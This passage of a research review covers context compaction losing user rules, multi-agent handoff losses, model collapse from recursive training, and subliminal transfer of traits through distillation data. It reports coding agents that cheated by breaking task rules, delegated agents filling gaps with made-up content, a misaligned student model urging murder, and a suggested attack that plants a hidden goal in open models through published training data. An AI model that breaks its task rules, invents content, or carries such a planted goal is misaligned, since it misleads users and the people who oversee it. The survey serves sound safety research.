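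The researchers varied the limit at which compaction started from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest limit and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. The scores of Opus 4.6 barely changed either. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to the limit. It scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward.

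Salle and colleagues think the scores held up because the agents had saved their work in files, which they could reopen if they forgot what they had programmed. The rules of the task were not in those files. In the programming task, the first message contained three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list lasting constraints.

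Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex an average of 2.73.

The loss was concentrated in the first summary. After ten compactions, 36% of the rules were left, whereas fewer than 3% would have been if each compaction had removed the same proportion of the remaining rules as the first. Part of the later, slower loss may reflect a change in which models were being averaged. Opus preserved the most rules but compacted less often than the GPT models, so the averages for later summaries depend more on the models that omit more.

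Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead have led to the rules being dropped, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The evidence that lost instructions change behavior therefore comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments, not from this one.

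Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. They identified 269 constraints, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

The likely reason is that a summary is meant to help the agent continue. To do that, the agent has to know what to build, but it doesn't have to know that the user wants to approve each step. Leaving out the approval requirement is selective omission, which can happen even if the model has no prior belief that users dislike approving things.

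Some systems, including Jiang and colleagues', keep the user's first message word for word. This protects any rules in that message, but not rules the user adds later. A separate list of rules would help preserve those.

### One question, five agents

In a running summary, the same model usually continues its own work. Many systems instead divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a worker and a reviewer. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions and the model GPT-4.1 mini:

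| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Two agents in a row | 41.2% |
| Three agents in a row | 43.5% |
| Five agents in a row | 22.5% |
| Three agents that pass on probabilities for the answers | 75.2% |

Each question had four options, so the relay of five did no better than guessing. More than two thirds of the loss came at the first handoff. The last row shows that the content of the messages mattered more than the number of agents. Strong models can copy a brief with almost no loss, so passing a question along need not cause losses this large.

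Ao and colleagues also prove that a series of agents without new evidence can't do better than an ideal decision maker who sees everything the first agent saw. If *Y* is the correct answer, *M*<sub>0</sub> the original information and *M*<sub>k</sub> the *k*th message, the total loss over *L* handoffs is

*I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>0</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>) + *I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>1</sub> | *M*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*<sub>L−1</sub> | *M*<sub>L</sub>)

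Each term measures how much information about the answer is lost from one message to the next. The formula applies when forecasts receive a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. No term can be negative, so rewording a message never helps an ideal reader, though new evidence can. Ao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on questions about an invented knowledge base rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when it could look things up.

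Neither this theorem nor the data-processing inequality predicts what replaces the lost information. An agent that has lost the question might pick a random letter or always pick C. If the correct answers were evenly distributed, both strategies would score about 25%. Counting how often each letter appears among the final answers would show whether the relay ended in a default answer or in random guessing.

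A shorter message can help a real model, which, unlike an ideal reader, can be distracted by extra text. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared relays of agents with a single agent that followed the same plan but could see the whole history. In simulated household tasks, one agent looked for an object and told the next where it was. On these tasks, the relays' success rate was 2 to 19 percentage points higher than the single agent's with all three models tested.

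On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the relays did worse with all three models, by 0.5, 8.6 and 1.4 points. That is about one, 18 and three of the 210 tasks, so only the second difference is substantial. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to exact details such as times and ID numbers, which a short message can easily omit.

For example, suppose one agent learns that a report is due on Thursday at 3 p.m. and asks another to schedule a review "before the deadline". The second agent can look up the deadline or ask for it. If it guesses instead, it will probably choose a time that seems normal for a report, perhaps Friday morning.

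This is how an omission can turn into drift. The first message was incomplete but true. Once the second agent has put the review in the calendar, later agents will see a definite time and have no reason to doubt it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a study of simulated companies, reports similar cases.

In this 2026 benchmark of business workflows, agents repeatedly delegated tasks without the information needed to do them. In some cases, the work then continued with placeholders or made-up content.

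Made-up content shows that a model filled a gap, but not that it used its default to do so. The best hint that models fall back on their defaults comes from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which compared single agents that searched for facts themselves with agents that delegated. The single agents were about equally accurate on facts from before and after their model's training data ended (0.77 and 0.75), while those that delegated lost about ten percentage points on the newer facts. On recent questions about countries' economic output, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.43 when it could delegate and to 0.35 when it had to.

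We would expect this if search results get lost before they reach the answering model and it falls back on its memory. Memory is often good enough for older facts, but it can't contain figures published after training. But poor searches by the delegated agents could also explain the gap. If the models did fall back on memory, many of their wrong answers should match older figures for the same country.

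## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

When each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, the text they produce loses variety. Keeping the original data limits the damage, and a steady supply of new real data can let the models keep improving. Chance alone can cause the loss of variety, so the loss is not in itself drift toward a prior. A chain moves in a consistent direction only if something favors some content over other content, such as a bias in how the models learn or a filter on the outputs used to train the next model.

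### Three ways to build the training data

The three main designs of recursive training differ in what each new model learns from:

- **Replacement:** the model sees only the latest model's output.
- **Accumulation:** the model sees the original real data and everything that earlier models have produced.
- **Mixing:** the model also gets fresh real data. Developers can combine this with either of the other designs.

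Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 newspaper reports about drug trials, and each model then generates 1,000 reports for training later models. Under replacement, the fifth model is trained only on the fourth model's reports. Under accumulation, it is trained on the 1,000 newspaper reports and 4,000 model-generated ones. With mixing, its training data might also include 100 new newspaper reports. The web resembles accumulation with mixing, since old pages stay online while people and models add new ones.

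### Why variety shrinks without any preference

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Each generation draws *m* numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) points out that the fitted variance is, on average, only (*m* − 1)/*m* times the previous curve's variance. This is because the fit measures spread around the sample's own average, and the numbers as a group always lie closer to that average than to the previous curve's mean.

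Under replacement, the same thing happens in every generation, so after *n* generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*n*</sup> · original variance

With 100 numbers per generation, the curve's expected variance falls by 1% each time and halves in 69 generations. With 1,000 numbers, halving takes 693 generations.

Dividing by *m* − 1 instead of *m* corrects the average variance across chains, but the variance of a typical chain still shrinks. With 100 numbers, each estimate of the variance is about 14% too high or too low. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% of the original variance. A few chains with a very large variance keep the average up while most of the others shrink.

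The mean also moves a little at random in each generation. With the uncorrected fit, these movements add up so that the variance lost within chains reappears as differences between them. If the original numbers averaged 50, one chain might shrink to a single value near 43 and another to a value near 61, but across many chains the final values would still average 50 and have the original variance.

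The same applies to categories. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a result for loops without real data in which only one outcome survives, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original share. Suppose one story in 100 has a heroine called Martha, and the next model learns from 100 stories. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions her, and a model that learns only from those stories has no examples of her to learn from. There is also a 1% chance that every story will eventually be about Martha.

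The same neutral copying drove GPT-4o mini's coin chains to all heads or all tails. A researcher who ran only one such chain might wrongly conclude that the model prefers the number 43 or the name Martha.

### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with a *Nature* article, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) summarizes its argument. Shumailov and colleagues proved that replacing the original data with model output leads to collapse for categorical and normal distributions, and they found severe degradation in experiments. In an earlier paper, they had added a small part of the original data to each generation's training data, which slowed the collapse but didn't stop it.

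Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They showed for linear models that the error stays bounded if each generation keeps all the earlier data. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened this result for linear regression. It showed that the error grows without limit with probability 1 if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and that keeping the earlier data prevents this, also with probability 1.

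Even if the error stays bounded, it can grow larger than it was at first. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that estimates an average from batches of equal size. The first batch is real data and the rest are the learner's own output. As the batches accumulate, the variance of its estimate rises to π²/6, or about 1.64, times the variance after the first batch. The learner would do better to keep its first estimate, because its own output contains no new information about the world.

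Fresh real data can reduce the error. Turgeman and Tirer analyzed a learner that keeps all its data and can't tell real from artificial examples. In their bell-curve model, its estimates converge to the truth exactly when

Σ<sub>t</sub> (real share of batch *t*) · (size of batch *t* / size of all data so far) = ∞

Each term measures how much fresh real information a batch adds relative to the whole collection. With batches of equal size, any constant real share is enough, even 1%. The share can also shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln *t* works, but 1/√*t* shrinks too fast.

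However, convergence may be far too slow to be useful. If artificial examples make up less than half of each batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with only real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it falls more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is artificial, and about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much if 99% is.

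Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model in this way. Its pictures became better than those of the first generation whenever they added some real images. Without new real images, the pictures never surpassed the first generation's, though there was a limit to how far their quality fell. When the share of artificial images was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

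Wang, Niu and Li extended the convergence result to many other types of model. They assume that the model would learn the real distribution at a steady rate from clean data. If the real data always have the same bias, the chain converges to the biased distribution instead of the true one. For example, a chain whose real data came from newspapers that mostly report successful trials would converge to an overly optimistic view of new drugs.

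Accumulation and mixing have other limits. Amin and colleagues proved that a common way to train classifiers, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on all the data so far, can stop improving once earlier models supply more than half of the labels. Other algorithms still succeed, at least if we ignore how much computation they need. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

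*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined training on a mix of real and synthetic data in each round, without accumulating data from earlier rounds. When only 10% of each round's data was real, errors built up and the distribution spread out, which is another way recursive training can go wrong.

| Design | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Variety disappears, and in linear regression the error grows without limit. | No real data after the first generation |
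| Accumulation without new real data | The error stays bounded but never disappears. | Proofs for linear models and bell curves |
| Accumulation with fresh real data | The model converges to the truth, sometimes extremely slowly. | Unbiased real data whose share doesn't shrink too fast |
| Mixing without accumulation | Errors can build up. | Diffusion models with 10% real data |

Models also learn from each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network. In one of its examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a model that learns from both that one and a stable source. A third model, which learns only from a model with stable sources, does not collapse. So a student can learn entirely from artificial data without collapsing if its teacher is reliable, but one unstable teacher can make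 it collapse.

Xie and Hu's review is more pessimistic than most of these results. They describe collapse as inevitable without real data and generally irreversible, and warn that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause it. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Turgeman and Tirer say that a chain avoids collapse if it eventually converges to the truth, while Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. Turgeman and Tirer's learner with 90% artificial data would avoid collapse by the first definition but not by the second.

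### Restarting from the same model or continuing with the last one

Developers of language models also have to choose each generation's starting weights. They can restart from the same base model each time and fine-tune it on the new data, or continue training the previous generation's model.

Only restarting resembles classical iterated learning, where every learner begins with the same prior. In the example about Dr. Osei's drug, each learner started with a prior probability of 0.8 that the drug works, so beliefs kept changing along the chain.

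Suppose instead that each learner inherits its predecessor's updated probability and treats the predecessor's sentence as new evidence. One favorable sentence raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.973, and a second raises it to 0.997. The sentences then become more and more one-sided, until the learners are practically certain. In about 80% of such chains they conclude that the drug works, and in about 20% that it doesn't, although none of them has seen any new patients. The original prior still determines how many chains reach each conclusion, but each chain then stays with the one it reached.

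In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two options using OPT-125M, a very small language model. They gave the model 1,000 short passages of software documentation, asked it to continue each one, and trained the next generation only on these continuations. They repeated this for 50 generations with the same passages as prompts.

To measure variety, they had each generation answer a fixed set of questions and converted every answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated

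log det *G* = Σ<sub>j</sub> log λ<sub>j</sub>

where λ<sub>j</sub> measures how much the answers extend in one of 384 directions. The sum falls when the answers become more alike. After 50 generations, it had fallen by 151 in the restarted chain and by 1,537 in the chain with inherited weights. Averaged over all directions, this means that λ fell by about a third in the first chain and by 98% in the second.

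The restarted chain had lost 150 by the tenth generation and then fluctuated without a clear trend. We would expect this from learners with a fixed prior, but the unchanging prompts could also have stabilized the chain.

The inherited chain was much more erratic. Its loss reached 656 in generation 11, fell to 266 in generation 16 and exceeded 1,200 by generation 20. In generation 35 it was 305, about twice the restarted chain's loss at that point. Gu and colleagues report one run of each chain, so the tenfold difference at the end is not a reliable estimate.

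Restarting didn't prevent repetition either. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the restarted chain and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the chain that wasn't restarted.

### Ten generations of language

Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu used restarts to test whether iterated learning can explain what recursive training does to language. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, they had LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages per generation, fine-tuned the original base model on them, and continued for ten generations. They discarded the earlier data and ran each condition five times. The theory led them to five predictions, and the results for LLaMA-2 agreed with all of them:

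- Rare sentence constructions disappear first. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, and the most common quarter kept 88%.
- Irregular forms become regular. In English, regularity rose from 62% to 87% as the models began to write "wringed" instead of "wrung". German and Turkish also became more regular.
- Constructions that depend on context, such as "It was Martha who called", disappear before basic sentence patterns. They lasted for 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7.
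- Compositionality first rises and then falls.
- The language narrows. The number of different words in use fell by half, from 28,412 to 14,209.

Guo and colleagues consider only the fourth prediction decisive, because other theories of collapse also predict some of the rest. They measured compositionality by checking whether sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Compositionality rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Their explanation, which follows Kirby's experiments, is that learning makes a language more systematic, but without a need to communicate the language eventually becomes degenerate.

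The early rise may have occurred simply because the first few generations removed irregularities from the human text. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues started other chains from an artificial text with a completely regular grammar. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. With Mistral, it peaked at 0.53. The final scores of the five ordinary LLaMA-2 runs ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, so a rise of 0.02 or less is too small to rule out the simpler explanation, though the later fall is large and consistent.

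The statistics make the evidence for a general law look stronger than it is. Five runs with different random seeds can show that a result repeats for one model, but not that it holds for other models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that with so few runs, their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards.

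### Did these chains reach a prior?

Guo and colleagues suggest that the endpoint represents the model's implicit prior over language, noting that the chains from natural and regular text ended with almost the same compositionality, 0.31 and 0.33. However, both chains started well above those values and were still changing at the end. A chain that started at 0.2 and rose would be much better evidence of a common attractor.

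The text of the first generation raises a bigger problem. According to the published procedure, the base model wrote it before any fine-tuning, so it gives an estimate of that model's default output. Its compositionality was 0.43 and its regularity 64%, and the chain moved away from both values over the next nine generations. If the models had been Bayesian learners with the base model's expectations as their prior, the chain should have stayed near those values. The estimate is imperfect because the base model was continuing short prompts instead of writing freely.

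The way the models generated text probably explains part of this. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, so each generation made common patterns a little more common. The effect was stronger at lower temperatures:

| Temperature | Compositionality in generation 10 | Regularity in generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 81% |

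This resembles the learners who pick the most likely hypothesis and thereby turn a weak preference into a strong one.

The verbs are still good evidence that something pushed the chains in a consistent direction. Random loss could remove "wrung" from the text, but it wouldn't replace it with "wringed" or make all three languages more regular. The models seem to have a bias toward regular patterns that shows up when they learn from limited text. That is a prior in the sense of an inductive bias, even though the base model normally writes "wrung".

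### Three filters

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a need to communicate would preserve compositionality. In one condition, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored every passage on whether it could be used to answer questions, whether it was consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. They used only the top-scoring 70% as training data in this condition, and a random 70% in another.

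| LLaMA-2, generation 10 | Compositionality | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.31 | 87% |
| Random 70% | 0.33 | 86% |
| Best 70% | 0.48 | 71% |
| Human-written text, for comparison | 0.43 | 61% |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the benefit of the other filter didn't come from using less data. An evaluator from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, produced nearly the same compositionality as LLaMA-2-13B.

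Guo and colleagues attribute this to communication, but no model had to understand another to complete a task. The evaluator only chose which passages to keep. With its help, compositionality also rose above that of both the starting text and human writing in general, so the filter did more than preserve the original language. It may have moved the language toward whatever the evaluator could process most easily.

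### Selection as a second force

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They keep answers that pass a test, that people prefer or that another model rates highly. Users select too when they share some outputs and ignore others. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe how this changes a chain. If users choose from a large number of outputs and the next model learns only from their choices, then

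*p*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) · *e*<sup>τ*r*(*x*)</sup>

Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the probability that generation *t* produces output *x*, *r*(*x*) is how much the users like it, and τ is how strongly their choices depend on *r*(*x*). The exponential factor applies in every generation, so small advantages compound.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of a model's summaries say that a drug "shortens recovery" and the rest say that it "may shorten recovery". Users see two random summaries at a time and pick one. When the two differ, they pick the more confident one 55% of the time. If *p* is the share of confident summaries, the next generation's share is

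*p*² + 0.55 · 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − 0.1*p*²

The share rises to only 10.9% after one generation, but passes 50% after 23 and reaches 90% after 44. This happens even if every model copies its training data perfectly and has no preference of its own. Unlike random loss, this effect moves repeated chains in the same direction.

Ferbach and colleagues found earlier that if users' preferences stay fixed, such a chain ends with only the outputs users like best. Wei and colleagues add that users may come to like what they see often. Any of several outputs can then come to dominate, and one will if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences. If developers mix in enough reference data, the chain instead approaches the same varied mix of outputs wherever it starts.

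Selection can also improve a model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained models on arithmetic problems that another model had solved. Without checks, a new model did worse than the one that had generated its data, even with 50 times as many training examples. When a perfect checker selected the correct solutions, accuracy nearly doubled.

Most verifiers are imperfect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a verifier that accepts or rejects each example based on limited information. Suppose the true value is 10, but the verifier's only information is that it lies between 9 and 13, so it accepts only examples that fit this range. At first this helps, because it removes the worst errors. But in the long run the estimate converges to 11, the center of the range, even though the range includes 10. A stricter verifier with the same center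 changes how fast the estimate converges, but the estimate still converges to 11.

Yi and colleagues also trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits it generated became clearer with a verifier and degraded severely without one. The verifier added information that the original 500 images did not contain.

Selection can look like drift toward the model's prior, especially if the same model writes and judges the texts. One way to tell them apart is to change only the judge. If a chain of drug summaries becomes more confident with one judge and more cautious with another, the judge's preferences are causing the change. If it becomes equally confident with both judges and with random selection, the models' own biases are a more likely cause.

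## Does a distilled model take on its teacher's values or keep its own?

A distilled model can take on its teacher's values even from data that never mention them, but this works best when teacher and student come from the same base model. When a series of models learn from one another, a trait that researchers implanted usually holds steady or fades. In the experiments so far, it grew reliably only when training pushed each new model away from the original.

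### Two pulls on a student

Training pulls a student toward its teacher's outputs, while the student's own starting dispositions hold it back. Let *b* be how often the base model shows some trait, and *t*<sub>n</sub> how often generation *n* shows it. If every student starts as a fresh copy of the base model, a simple model of the chain is

*t*<sub>n+1</sub> = *b* + *k* · (*t*<sub>n</sub> − *b*)

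Here *k* is the share of the teacher's difference from the base model that the student picks up, like the weight λ of the Gaussian learner. If *k* = 1, every student copies its teacher exactly. The trait fades toward the base model's level if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

As an invented example, suppose a base model calls new drugs "promising" in 20% of its summaries, and a developer fine-tunes a teacher to do so in 80%. If *k* is 0.9, the first student does so in 74% of its summaries and the tenth in 41%, even though each student closely resembles its teacher. A chain that starts below 20% would rise toward that figure, as with the Gaussian learner.

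If each student inherits its teacher's weights instead, its starting dispositions are the teacher's, and nothing pulls the chain back toward 20%.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a surprisingly strong pull toward the teacher, which they call subliminal learning. They published the study in *Nature* in April 2026. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They told GPT-4.1 to love a certain animal or tree, for example owls.
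2. This teacher wrote lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter removed every answer that broke the required format or referred to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists.
5. They asked this student for its favorite animal or tree.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time. Control students, which had learned from a teacher with no favorite, mentioned it 12% of the time. Both groups trained on numbers, so the number training alone can't explain the difference.

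Preferences also passed through computer code. Teachers that the researchers had trained to behave badly produced misaligned students, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. One student told a user who was tired of her husband, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," a reply that Live Science used as the title of its article. Students also became misaligned when these teachers wrote correct-looking solutions to math problems. Control students of well-behaved teachers didn't give such answers.

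The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5.

### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. A simplified version of the argument starts with a teacher and student that have identical weights. A little fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For any input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ.

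If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the step size. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, we multiply the two:

Δ · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers, because the same weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals. If the student started from different weights, its output would differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the argument would not apply.

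Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. A student trained only on a teacher's numerical outputs could recognize digits, in some cases without training on any images of digits.

But the argument covers only one small training step, and it concerns the student's weights rather than its behavior. It doesn't guarantee that a student whose weights move toward those of a teacher that favors owls will output "owl" more often.

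### Where the effect fails

The effect replicates, but unevenly across models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B and added Ministral 8B. The effect was largest in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

They also tested preferences for actors and politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, but generally less well than training on numbers. However, Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. For many students of animal-favoring teachers, the share of valid answers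 also fell from about 99% to 50%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured students before and after training on numbers:

| Trait | Qwen2.5 7B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
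| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The Llama students picked up almost nothing from their teachers except the preference for owls. Results also varied greatly between runs. For Qwen's tiger preference, the standard deviation was 25.9 points, larger than the average.

### Movement along a trait direction

To explain how such a weak signal adds up, Liu, Dong and colleagues compare how probable a list of numbers *r* is with and without the instruction to love owls:

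*G* = log *p*(*r* | owl prompt) − average of log *p*(*r* | neutral prompt)

*G* can be positive or negative for a single list. Its average over the lists the owl-loving teacher writes can't be negative, and is positive whenever the owl prompt changes the teacher's numbers at all. So if the student is a copy of the same model, each list tends to push it slightly in the direction an owl prompt would.

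The effect of one list is barely detectable. After a single training step, *G* correlated only 0.05 to 0.27 with the student's movement in that direction. After 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85, with students trained on higher-*G* lists moving further. Penalizing movement in this direction reduced Qwen's owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7% and its malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, which is good evidence that the movement helps cause the behavior. The movement isn't sufficient, though, because some Llama students moved in the measured direction and still didn't name the animal.

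Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a similar direction in the models' internal activity. When they removed it from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to an ordinary Qwen model didn't make it favor that animal, and students didn't acquire any of these four preferences either. So what a student can pick up depends partly on what its base model already represents well.

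Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Blank and colleagues found it with low-rank training but not when they trained all the weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find it when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model.

### How strict is the family limit?

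Tang and colleagues also question whether teacher and student need the same base model. They used families of small models that differ in only one respect at a time, such as their random initial weights or the order of their training data. They then counted how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
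|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so the limit isn't absolute. But the effect is much weaker across models, and the largest cross-model gains in Pythia often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

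Transfer between model families is also weak in larger models. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma on each other's numbers, using only the quarter of the lists with the strongest signal by each student's own measure. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of answers when the teacher was the same model and in 1% to 2% when it wasn't. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill. A Qwen student improved at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

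Having a different base model may not protect a student from its teacher's preferences when the teacher passes on more than sampled numbers. In many distillation systems, the student also sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage under this method for students that shared the teacher's base model. The probabilities can directly reveal a preference for bears, even if the word "bear" never appears in the text. When the researchers hid the probabilities of animal names, students picked up much less of the preference.

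Subliminal learning moves a student toward its teacher, since a student that kept its own dispositions would answer like the control students. But it can still spread dispositions within a model family. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, accidentally makes it flatter users, and then trains the next version on math exercises the model wrote. A filter for flattery would not flag the exercises, but the next version could also learn to flatter if it comes from the same base model. Models from that family would then become more alike, while other families would mostly keep their own dispositions.

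Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could exploit this effect by giving an open model a hidden goal and publishing useful training data that the model wrote. Anyone who fine-tuned the same base model on this data might then give their own model the same goal.

### Can training overwrite a student's own values?

How much of its own values a student keeps also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They first trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose answers ranged from always Republican to almost always Democratic, then trained each again on new mixtures of answers.

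With supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the starting point hardly mattered. All eleven versions became balanced when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and moving an extreme model back to the middle required a clear majority of opposing answers.

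On questions the training data covered, fine-tuning also exaggerated modest majorities, so the model favored the majority side by more than the data did. This amplified the data's tendency, which was not necessarily the model's own.

Liu, Xu and colleagues then used the Llama models as teachers. They report that political and other preferences transferred to the students even though the distillation data contained no opinion questions. The students included small Qwen and OLMo models, so preferences may transfer between model families more easily through ordinary tasks than through lists of numbers.

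### Ten generations of owls

None of these experiments shows what happens over several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the owl experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those lists. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next. Only the original teacher saw the word "owl" in training.

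The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated base model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. If every generation had kept 55.6% of the previous generation's rate, the tenth would have mentioned owls in 0.3% of answers. After the first students, the rate fell by an average of only about 10% per generation, so *k* in the simple model rises from 0.56 to about 0.9. One possible reason is that the original teacher learned from text about owls, while all later models learned from numbers.

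These rates come from three chains, and the researchers had chosen two of the teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, so the filter removed nearly all of its output, and the trait disappeared.

The slow decline fits a pull back toward the base model, but this test is as one-sided as the toxicity one. The base model never mentions owls, so a pull toward it could only lower the owl rate. Starting with a teacher that never mentions dogs would test the opposite direction, because ordinary Qwen names dogs in about 10% of its answers. If Qwen's own dispositions pull the chain back, mentions of dogs should gradually return.

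Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can disappear from a model's answers while a trace of it remains in the model's internal activity. Without Qwen's usual system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original teachers on every question. Adding one student's shift to the base model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt.

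### Does training on its own output make a trait grow?

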